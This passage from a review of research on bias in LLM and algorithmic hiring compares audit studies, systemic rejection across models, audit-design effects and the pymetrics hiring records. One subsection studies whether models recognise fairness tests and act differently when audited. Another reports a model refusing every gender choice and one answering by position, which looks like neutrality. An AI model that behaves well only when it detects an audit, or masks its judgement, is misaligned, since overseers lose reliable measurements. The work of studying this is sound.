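The two large gaps in favour of white names may reflect how common the names are in training text rather than a judgement about applicants. The base version of Granite 4 gave no significant weight to whether an applicant's skills, title or degree matched the job, and a model that ignores the profiles but has to produce one of two names may produce the more common one. The gaps are therefore unreliable evidence for the apparent reversal between model generations that Gao and colleagues reported.

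The shift against older applicants may also partly reflect models starting to use the information in the profiles. Four of the ten base models (Ernie 4.5, Falcon H1, GLM 4 and Qwen 3.5) already gave much more weight to matching skills than the other six. In the published results for each model, these four shifted against older applicants by only about 1 point on average, compared with about 5 points for the other six. The only two models that shifted in favour of older applicants are among these four. However, ten models is a very small sample, and GLM 4, one of the four, went from 6 points against older applicants to 13.

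Bone and colleagues could also test versions of Olmo 3 saved between the steps of post-training. The gap against older applicants grew from 5 points in the base model to 10 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It hardly changed in the later steps, where the model learns from comparisons between answers and from rewards for correct ones. The weight the model gave to qualifications also rose most during supervised fine-tuning. If the same holds for other models, developers may find it hard to remove the bias without losing some of the improvement in judgement.

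Asking models for their opinions on age would not have revealed this. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models how strongly they agreed with statements about hiring. All ten rejected the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers overall.

### Rejection by nearly every model at once

If one employer's model rejects an applicant unfairly, the applicant can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if other employers' models reject the applicant too. Bone and colleagues therefore measured what they call systemic exclusion. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models each chose the applicant in fewer than half of its 20 attempts.

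By this measure, the base models systemically rejected 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models 17.3%. If each model had independently been as likely to reject an applicant as not, the expected figure would be

(10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

because there are 11 ways for at least nine of ten models to reject someone, out of 1,024 equally likely combinations. If all ten models had made identical decisions, it would be about half.

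Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. Averaging a model's decisions over the eight versions of each contest removes the effect of group. The correlation between two models' averaged decisions rose by 0.38 with post-training, while the correlation between their biases rose by only 0.09. Measures of how well an applicant matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' decisions and 16.5% in the post-trained models' decisions. Race, gender and age together explained about 1.5% in both.

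Systemic rejection was more common after post-training for all eight combinations of race, gender and age. Its rate ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% across these groups in the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% in the post-trained models. After post-training, it averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The gap between the most and least affected groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8, so whether post-training made systemic rejection more unequal depends on the measure.

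These percentages do not estimate how many people would fail to find work, because every model compared the applicant with the same rival, whereas real applicants face different competitors at each employer. A systemically rejected applicant is one who lost to that rival in nearly every model. The percentages also depend heavily on the task. When the models instead rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, systemic rejection rates ranged across groups from 0.4% to 0.9% in base models and from 47% to 55% in post-trained ones. The older groups again had the higher rates.

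In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring from a larger pool. They had 20 post-trained and commercial models score 60 real résumés, and assumed that each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and the study did not vary race, gender or age. There is also some evidence from real hiring, where Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all of them.

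Correlated decisions can help some applicants. When Kim and colleagues gave every firm one vacancy to fill, the number of people hired no longer depended on how much the models agreed. If all firms used the same model, the people it ranked highest got many offers and could pick the job they liked best. Hired applicants therefore got, on average, a more preferred job than when firms ranked people independently. That average leaves out everyone who wasn't hired, so the concern about people whom every model ranks low remains.

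### Where the two hiring studies agree

Each effect in this table is the change, in points, in an applicant's chance of beating the same rival when only the applicant's group changes. For the study by Wang and colleagues, this is half the gap between the chances of two equally qualified people from different groups.

| | Wang and colleagues | Bone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Stated gender, race and disability | Names and graduation years |
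| Application | Generated résumé | Short profile |
| Matched pairs | Ten, from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families | Ten, from ten developers |
| Being a woman, base to post-trained | +0.6 to +3.2 | +2.0 to +3.1 |
| Being Black, base to post-trained | +0.5 to +2.4 | −0.3 to +1.2 |
| Being disabled, base to post-trained | −0.9 to −2.2 | Not tested |
| Being older, base to post-trained | Not tested | −2.1 to −5.7 |

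In each study, post-training made models much more responsive to qualifications, and the post-trained models favoured women by about 3 points on this scale. The studies differ on how much of that advantage comes from post-training. When names signalled gender, about two-thirds of it was already present in the base models.

Post-trained models disfavoured disabled people in one study and older people in the other, two groups that hiring audits have tested less often. This fits the idea that post-training teaches models to protect the groups that appear most in discussions of discrimination. But no study has tested disability and age in the same models. In both studies, many of the base models also made little use of the résumés, which weakens the evidence that post-training itself caused the disadvantage.

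The difference in cues probably explains part of the disagreement. In the earlier tests of Claude 2.0, racial effects were also much smaller with names than with stated labels. Olmo 3 is the only model generation both studies tested. With names, post-training removed its 2-point preference for Black applicants and left its preference for women unchanged. With labels, the internal measure for the 32-billion-parameter model moved in favour of both groups. Post-training may have changed how the model reacts to the words "Black" and "female" more than how it reacts to names such as Lakisha, although the studies also differed in prompts and used slightly different versions of the model.

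### A hiring test that found no gap

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found no significant differences in hiring by race or sex. They tested three small post-trained models on the 111 information technology résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used, with names suggesting Black and white men and women. The models answered "yes" or "no" to each résumé.

This is weak evidence against the other two studies, because the test was too small to detect gaps of the size they found. The largest difference between men and women of the same race was 3.6 points, or four résumés. For the two Gemma models, the 95% intervals around each group's acceptance rate extend 7 to 9 points in either direction. Llama-3-8B accepted about 95% of every group, which left little room for a gap. The intervals were also calculated as if the groups were separate samples, although the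 same résumés appeared under every kind of name. A paired test could have been more precise.

The paper mainly argues that a model can have biased associations that don't show in its decisions. The researchers used the kind of method that Karvonen and Marks used for race and gender to find a direction in the activations that represents expertise. They based it on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences by beginners. Pushing a model's activations along this direction changed its hiring decisions. For example, pushing Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its acceptance rate from 95% to 41%.

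Fuentes and Mueller found that when users asked work-related questions and mentioned their own race, gender or income, the models' activations pointed towards expertise more strongly for some groups than for others. The evidence is less clear for hiring, where the paper's main text reports internal differences between groups but its appendix finds no significant ones. Fuentes and Mueller compared base and post-trained versions only on the work-related questions, where post-training mostly left the order of the groups unchanged.

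### Stereotypes that survive post-training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 versions of models saved during training and found that stereotypes form early and then change little. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the increase in stereotyping happened in the first 7% of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They conclude that developers need to tackle bias at this stage instead of relying on post-training, a conclusion that seems to contradict the hiring studies.

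Their measure compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. It does not involve decisions about people, so post-training can change whom a model picks for a job even if the model still gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) had models write about invented workers without telling them the workers' gender. Post-training made the models write about women more often across occupations, but the base model's stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted.

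Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring. Their base models had no preference between men and women in the most male-dominated occupations and slightly favoured women in the most female-dominated ones. Post-training raised women's chances in both groups of occupations but did not significantly change the difference between the groups. The post-trained models therefore favoured women even in male-dominated jobs, whereas the models in the November 2026 PNAS study scored women lower in those jobs.

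## How the design of the audit changes its result

Hiring audits differ in their models, résumés, cues and questions, so comparing two published studies rarely shows which difference changed the result. An experiment can show this by keeping the models and applications the same and varying only the audit's design. Rozado did this on a small scale and found that models preferred women when comparing two CVs but scored men and women almost equally when rating CVs one at a time. Two studies from 2026 vary the design more systematically and reach different conclusions about how much it matters.

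### Requests for aid in three formats

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. Lukk wrote 75 requests by hand, modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns, and made eight versions of each, using names that suggest a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, for a total of 600. People expect those with these names to be similarly competent and hard-working, so those associations are less likely to have caused any gap between groups.

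In separate tasks, the models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several requests. The table compares each group with White claimants.

| | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | no significant difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 positions lower (not significant) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 positions lower |

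The same models favoured minority claimants in single ratings and penalised some of them in rankings. Only Asian claimants had significant results in both directions, and those results were close to the significance threshold. The effects were also small. A penalty of 0.067 positions amounts to finishing one place lower in one of every 15 rankings.

Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why earlier audits contradict each other. They can't explain all of the disagreement, because four of the earlier studies Lukk lists presented applicants one at a time and still reported a penalty for women or minorities.

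### Dividing money in transparent and disguised audits

Lukk compared transparent and disguised audits on the tasks with several requests. A transparent set for race contained the same request four times, each with a name from a different racial group. In a disguised set, each name came with a different request. Across the disguised sets, every group appeared equally often with each request and in each place in the list, so the averages were still comparable.

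The typical model gave all four claimants the same amount in every transparent set, but in only 2% of disguised sets. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which gave equal amounts in only about a third of transparent sets. The average gap between White and other claimants was $36 in transparent audits and $121 in disguised ones, while the gender gap rose from $25 to $102. Claimants in the race sets received $2,500 on average, so $121 is about 5% of a typical award.

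These figures measure the size of each model's gap and ignore which group it favoured, so chance alone can produce them. If random error in each model's gap had a standard deviation of $100, the average gap would be about $80 even without any bias. Splitting the money equally removes this error along with any bias, so part of the rise from $36 to $121 may be noise, and the rise doesn't show that the models were hiding a prejudice against minorities.

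The stated cause of the need affected how much people received far more than race or gender did. In one scenario, a tenant has fallen behind on rent after losing the use of a car. Depending on the version, the car was damaged in an accident, broke down because the tenant had put off a repair, or crashed when the tenant was driving drunk. Across all scenarios, people with an external cause received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused the problem, who received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Saying that the person had begun to address the stigmatised cause raised the amount by another $795. Without Grok 4.20, which added $3,508, the increase was about $590.

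The gap between external and self-inflicted causes depends on the instructions. On a subset of requests, telling the models to judge who was most deserving raised the median gap from $165 to $381.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs with job applications, credit files and emergency patients. They used the same 40 names as Lukk and sent 40,726 requests to two open models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). The models rated single applications, gave yes-or-no answers on them, and ranked sets of four. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings.

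The 36 planned comparisons covered four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each compared with White applicants, and women compared with men) in three formats and three domains. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Their main test was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. Black applicants were also an odd choice for this test, since Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The same comparison for Asian job applicants showed no reversal either, but its interval was even wider.

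A small preference for Black names in ratings may be real. In hiring it was about half the size of Lukk's. In lending it was 0.045 points (interval 0.016 to 0.074), which would have been significant if it had been the only planned test. When the researchers let two of the models reason before rating job applicants, the preference fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

The yes/no hiring decisions favoured White names by only 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 points in their favour to 0.2 points in favour of Black names. Each racial group had 600 decisions, so the gap is about one decision. The names changed almost no answers, perhaps because few of the 12 profiles were borderline. Other applications could produce a larger gap, so this result may not rule out one like the 2.1 points Kline and colleagues found among employers.

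### What the null result excludes

An audit has a null result when it finds no significant difference. Vohra and Ravikiran tested how small a difference their audit could have detected by adding disparities of known size, measured in standard deviations, to the triage rankings and trying to recover them.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
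| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

Lukk's ranking penalty for Asian claimants would be about 0.06 on this scale. The analysis could reliably detect disparities of 0.25 or more, but not one as small as this disputed penalty. Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the statistics, not whether the models detected the names.

The equivalence tests are stronger evidence. In hiring, they ruled out any ranking difference between Black and White names larger than 0.052 positions, which rules out a penalty of the published size. In all three domains, the ratings also ruled out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's.

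The rankings in lending and triage are inconclusive about the published penalty. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was 0.132 positions in lending, about twice the penalty, and 0.232 in triage, about three and a half times the penalty. Even if the lending estimate had been exactly zero, its 90% interval would have extended 0.077 positions in each direction and so would still have included the penalty.

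The hiring result also has a gap, because its bound covers Black names but not Asian names, and Lukk's penalty was for Asian claimants. The models could declare ties, so the test gives little evidence of what happens when a model must rank every applicant in strict order.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. The models ranked Asian claimants 0.064 positions lower and rated Black claimants 0.193 points higher, the same directions as before, but both intervals included zero. The researchers suspect that something about the aid requests produces the reversal. The ban on ties could also have contributed, or the original effects could be partly due to chance.

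The order of the applicants had a clearer effect than their race. In the disguised rankings, applicants at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so position may not matter more. But an employer who lists applications in order of arrival could give early applicants an advantage at least as large as any racial preference in this study.

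### Whether models recognise an audit

A model might split its choices equally because it recognises a test for bias and behaves well in response. Shafiei and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why results differed between labelled groups and groups hidden in a puzzle. To examine this possibility, Vohra and Ravikiran added two kinds of control set to their rankings. In one, the four applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In the other, they differed in quality, as in the disguised sets, but all four names came from the same group.

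In a new conversation, they then showed each model a request it had answered and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five options, including routine processing, a test of decision quality and a test of fairness. The other let the model answer in its own words, and a program searched the answer for keywords.

| What differed between the four applications | Ranked all four equal | Chose "test of fairness" from the options | Described a fairness test in its own words |
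|---|---|---|---|
| Race only (transparent) | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models chose the fairness option for 70% of disguised audits, but also 74% of the time when the applications had no racial difference to notice, so the 70% figure is weak evidence that they saw through the disguise. Offering the option evidently prompted many of these answers, since only 2% of the models' own descriptions of disguised audits mentioned a fairness test. Gemini and Kimi K3 chose the option for every disguised set, while Qwen chose it for a third. Gemini also chose it for 96% of single applications, so its answers are little indication of what it had noticed.

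Neither question reveals what a model was considering when it ranked the applicants. A model may work out the purpose of a request only when asked about it. The keyword search may also have missed some descriptions.

A simpler explanation for the ties than hidden bias is that ranking two applications equally is sensible when they differ only in a name or a hobby, and the instructions allowed it. The models treated hobbies just as they treated race, so the ties aren't specific to protected groups. Recognizing a test may still have influenced the models, because they described both kinds of near-identical set, those varying race and those varying hobbies, as fairness tests equally often.

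A transparent ranking therefore reveals little about how a model would choose between applicants who differ in other ways. Matched pairs shown in separate prompts are less exposed to this problem, because no prompt shows both applications. When asked to answer in their own words, the models never described an application shown alone as a fairness test.

### Forced choices, ties and refusals

An audit can find a gap between groups when the model must choose one of two candidates, but no gap when it may call them equal. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés had no names, but a section on activities and interests hinted at an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background. When the models had to pick one candidate, the comparison with Anglo candidates produced an impact ratio of 0.39, far below the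 four-fifths threshold. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious. They found that forced choices depended heavily on which candidate appeared first, and that résumés with neutral activities beat those hinting at any of the five backgrounds. When candidates were scored separately, the average difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. But a model that declares a tie may still slightly favour one candidate. This does no harm if the employer interviews both, but it could decide who gets the interview if the employer has only one place and makes the model choose.

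The format can also change which group an audit appears to favour. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt ten published or custom tests and ran them on the same ten models. The models leaned towards women when they had to choose between equal job candidates, but towards male stereotypes when they wrote freely about people in various occupations. In another forced-choice test, they picked the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions.

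Eight of the ten tests detected gender bias, but they did not agree on which models were the most biased. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and chance alone would give about 0.12. The tests were short, with 12 to 40 items each, so weak agreement could have gone unnoticed. Adding six weaker models, which should have been easier to tell apart, did not produce agreement either. A company that picks the model with the best score on one bias test therefore has little reason to expect it to do best on another.

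Refusals also complicate such comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every choice between a man and a woman and gave no usable answer when the candidates differed in age, but it usually chose a candidate when they differed in social class. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome. Counting them as unbiased decisions would reward a model for not answering, and excluding the model would hide behaviour that may be appropriate.

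### Why an audit may find no gap

A null result may reflect equal treatment, too little data, or a cue that the model barely detected.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) examined demographic cues in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. The researchers indicated the user's race with a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, then asked the models whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of Black users as Black from labels, but only 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the list of names.

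When asked directly, models often correctly identify the demographic group a name suggests, as Gaebler and colleagues found with job applications, but they may not make the same inference while answering another question. GPT-5.2 recommended a salary $1,239 lower when it inferred that a user was Black than when it inferred that the user was white. If it rarely infers race, the average gap between names will be small, even though some users may get worse advice.

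For race, changing the cue reversed the result in eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice. An audit with a single cue would have given a result in the opposite direction from most cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. Some of this variation may not be due to race itself, because dialect changes the wording of the whole request. One model responded strongly to African American dialect although it never identified those users as Black.

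A gap can also be zero because the model ignores the content. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" to a moral dilemma 20 times out of 20, then did the same after they swapped the options. Averaging the two orders gave a 50–50 split, which looks like neutrality. The model showed this pattern in 61% of the dilemmas when the researchers used it through a command-line program, but in only 22% when they let it reason first. In a hiring audit that runs every pair in both orders, the same habit could look like equal treatment of men and women.

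*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for a model that looks fair because it can't judge candidates. Webster tested the free versions of eight AI services on three résumés under 18 names, and on the same résumés without names. For both the finance and human resources jobs, the fast version of Grok gave every group the same average score as it gave the nameless résumés.

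Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. For a human resources post, Grok gave 92 out of 100 to the human resources manager, 92 to a call-centre manager from a bank and 89 to a finance manager. ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24. For a finance director's job, Grok also gave 92 to a service worker's résumé full of misused financial terms.

Grok gave another service worker's résumé only 15 when the financial terms were missing, so it seems to have responded to vocabulary more than to relevant experience. Its equal scores for the finance and human resources candidates are weak evidence of fairness, because it would have given a high score to almost anyone whose résumé contained the right words.

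An audit can deal with this problem by first checking that the model recognises better candidates. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) ran this check on three current models, then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the instructions and adding language about cultural fit. The effects of race and gender remained very small. This is better evidence of equal treatment than a null result from a single prompt, though one of the models reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status. The audit also found an apparent preference for more experienced candidates, but most of it came from how the researchers had built the résumés.

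### The minimum to demand of an audit

Before relying on an audit, a reader should look for at least the following:

- **The decision the employer will actually use.** An audit of single ratings can't vouch for a forced ranking, and the prompt should contain what the real one will. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic company details was enough to create gaps.
- **Proof that the model can do the task.** It should prefer qualified candidates to unqualified ones, and the test should include enough borderline candidates for a preference to show.
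- **More than one cue.** The researchers should check that the model notices each cue and report the results separately.
- **A measure of ordinary variation.** *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) runs unchanged CVs several times, so that the researchers can compare the effect of a name with the differences that occur anyway.
- **Every kind of answer.** The audit should report ties, refusals and the share of comparisons in which the model picked the same position in both orders, alongside each group's acceptance rate.
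- **The smallest gap it could have detected.** If the audit concludes that there is no meaningful gap, it should state what size would have been meaningful and show that the data exclude it.

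## Records of real applicants and audits required by law

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody's job depended on the model's answer. Records of real hiring cover decisions that did affect people, but a researcher can't go back and change an applicant's race while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can use the records to find which groups advance less often, but they usually can't determine why.

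The largest collection of such records comes from Pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. Its system, which was not a language model, scored how applicants played online games and recommended some of them based on their play. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people made from December 2018 to December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The results don't show how a language model would have treated these applicants, but any screening system raises the same measurement problems.

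### From games to recommendations

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers made the final decision, but each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection.

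Racial disparities remained even though the models had no names or résumés to work from and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each one. In an interview, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that some behaviour in the games may act as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to the poverty line may have learned to treat risk differently. Pymetrics also trained each model on the client's existing staff, who may not have been very diverse.

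### Passing overall and failing by position

Pymetrics researchers had earlier pooled the company's recommendations across all positions and found no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also found none in the pooled data, but they did find such differences when they tested each position separately. The last column of the table counts positions where an impact ratio below 0.8 remained significant after correction.

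| Group | Acceptance rate, all positions pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

(The pooled ratios here come from dividing the acceptance rates. The paper also gives an "aggregate" ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, which appears to be an average of the ratios at individual positions. Both are above 0.8.)

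The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. The 82 positions with adverse impact received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, mistakenly gives 26% as the share of applicants rather than applications.

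If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those 82 positions as often as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, or 7.5% of all the applications they made. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320, or 3.8%. Adverse impact by gender was much lower, with 17 positions disadvantaging women and one disadvantaging men.

An invented example with two positions shows how pooling can hide disparities:

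| | Black applicants accepted | White applicants accepted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71, against White applicants |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, against Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but an audit that pools them finds perfect equality. Pooling therefore hides the disadvantage that Black applicants face in finance.

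Bana says the real data looked roughly like this, but large gaps against White applicants occurred at only four positions. Pooling probably hid gaps mostly by diluting them with positions where acceptance rates were nearly equal. Suppose ten positions each get 100 Black and 100 White applicants, and all ten accept 60% of the White applicants. One position accepts 42% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70, and the other nine accept 57%, a ratio of 0.95. The pooled ratio is 0.925.

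Pooling can also create a disparity that does not exist at any single position. Suppose one job accepts 80% of every group and another accepts 40% of every group. If three-quarters of White applicants apply for the easier job and three-quarters of Black applicants apply for the harder one, the pooled acceptance rates are 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71. Testing each position separately avoids this error too, but many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test, so a real disparity there can easily go undetected.

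### Applicants whom no position accepted

Bommasani and colleagues also followed the same people from one application to the next. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 applicants made exactly ten applications, so the 4% represents about 21 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once through pymetrics.

If the decisions for each position were independent and each position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation (0.418⁴), as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The researchers calculated the expected rate using each position's own rejection rate instead of the average, and systemic rejection was still more common than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications.

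Part of the reason is that Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who applied again within that time could not improve their results. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, which would give the same person the same score at each employer.

But some applicants would also be rejected consistently if they were less suitable for the jobs they applied for. The researchers had no independent measure of suitability, so they couldn't separate this explanation from the effect of relying on one vendor. Bone and colleagues had the same problem when they compared the ten language models.

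They also analysed the applications that Kline and colleagues had sent from invented applicants to 108 large companies, and found that systemic rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which left no weak candidates for every employer to reject. Real applicants differ in appeal, and independent human recruiters would probably agree about some of them too.

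The models always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models and got results for 939 people. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that had assessed similar applicants. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

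### Gaps in the pymetrics records

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers chose whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers think they therefore undercounted the people affected and missed some positions. The 10.6% could be too high or too low, since applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't, and positions with race data may differ from those without.

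Many of the decisions may also fall outside US law. Of the applicants, 16% reported living in the United States, 54% gave no country, and the most common city was London. Even for US jobs, the records don't show that an employer broke the law, because the researchers could not check whether the games predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory test would have worked as well. The researchers also didn't know whom the employers hired.

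The Stanford HAI summary goes too far in claiming that the tools "increase racial bias", because the study didn't compare pymetrics with human recruiters assessing the same people. Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

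### Language models and real résumés

Real records of decisions by language models are harder to find. The nearest equivalent is a test that gave models the résumés of real applicants after employers had already decided. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) took about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, using candidates who had declared their race, gender or both. The researchers removed names, locations and other personal details, then asked nine models to score how well each résumé fitted the job.

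All four researchers work for Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, and they compared the language models with Eightfold's own product, Match Score. They counted a score at or above a model's median as an acceptance. The table gives acceptance rates for Match Score and the two language models whose results they published by group.

| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
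| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |
| Lowest impact ratio for race | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Across the nine language models, the lowest impact ratio for race ranged from 0.64 for o3-mini to 0.81 for DeepSeek R1. Gender differences were smaller, with ratios from 0.85 to nearly 1. GPT-4o came closer to equality between men and women than Match Score did.

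In both language models shown here, Asian applicants had the highest acceptance rate, and White applicants' rate was only about 3 percentage points higher than Black applicants'. The low ratios for race therefore don't show a preference for White applicants over Black ones. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 is for Native American applicants, and its 95% interval is about 0.70 to 0.85, so the true ratio may be above the four-fifths threshold. Reporting the lowest ratio among seven groups also exaggerates disparities, because the smallest groups are the most likely to have low ratios by chance.

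Match Score was the most accurate and the most equal across racial groups. It scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. A candidate counted as successful if the employer took a step such as inviting them to an on-site interview or making an offer. But the data came from an audit of Eightfold's own system, so some employers may have seen Match Score's rating before deciding. If the ratings influenced their decisions, Match Score would look more accurate relative to the language models than it really was. Eightfold had also trained Match Score on hiring data, while the language models had only a general prompt.

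Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that outcomes are fairest when a system never considers race or sex. Their results don't support this, because none of the language models received that information either, so removing names can't explain why Match Score's outcomes were more equal.

### Why a difference between groups doesn't identify its cause

Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the disparities to bias inside the language models, but they acknowledge that people's choices about which jobs to apply for limit what they can conclude about bias.

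Suppose a job requires a licence, which 60 of 100 White applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants have. A model that accepts everyone with a licence and nobody else has an impact ratio of 0.70, although changing an applicant's race would never change its decision. The disparity may still be unfair because of the requirement itself, for instance if the job doesn't need the licence.

Equal acceptance rates are just as ambiguous. If 50 White and 60 Black applicants had the licence and the model accepted 50 of each, the rates would match even though the model had turned away ten qualified Black applicants.

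Researchers can compare applicants with similar qualifications, but only using the information in the records. This limitation led economists to send out invented applications. Researchers can also compare acceptance rates among just the candidates who later succeeded. Anzenberg and colleagues had the data to do this but published only the overall rates for each group. Comparing successful candidates would also be flawed, since an employer's decision about who succeeded may be biased too.

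Researchers can test résumé screening directly by putting two different names on the same real file, as Gaebler and colleagues did. They can't do this with the pymetrics games, because a record of someone popping balloons has no name or label to change. They can only measure the disparity and ask whether the test predicts performance well enough to justify it.

### What New York City requires

New York City was the first place to make employers publish such figures. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring and promotion tools for disparate impact, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must have it audited every year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The vendor may arrange the audit, but neither its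 staff nor anyone who helped develop the tool may carry it out. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

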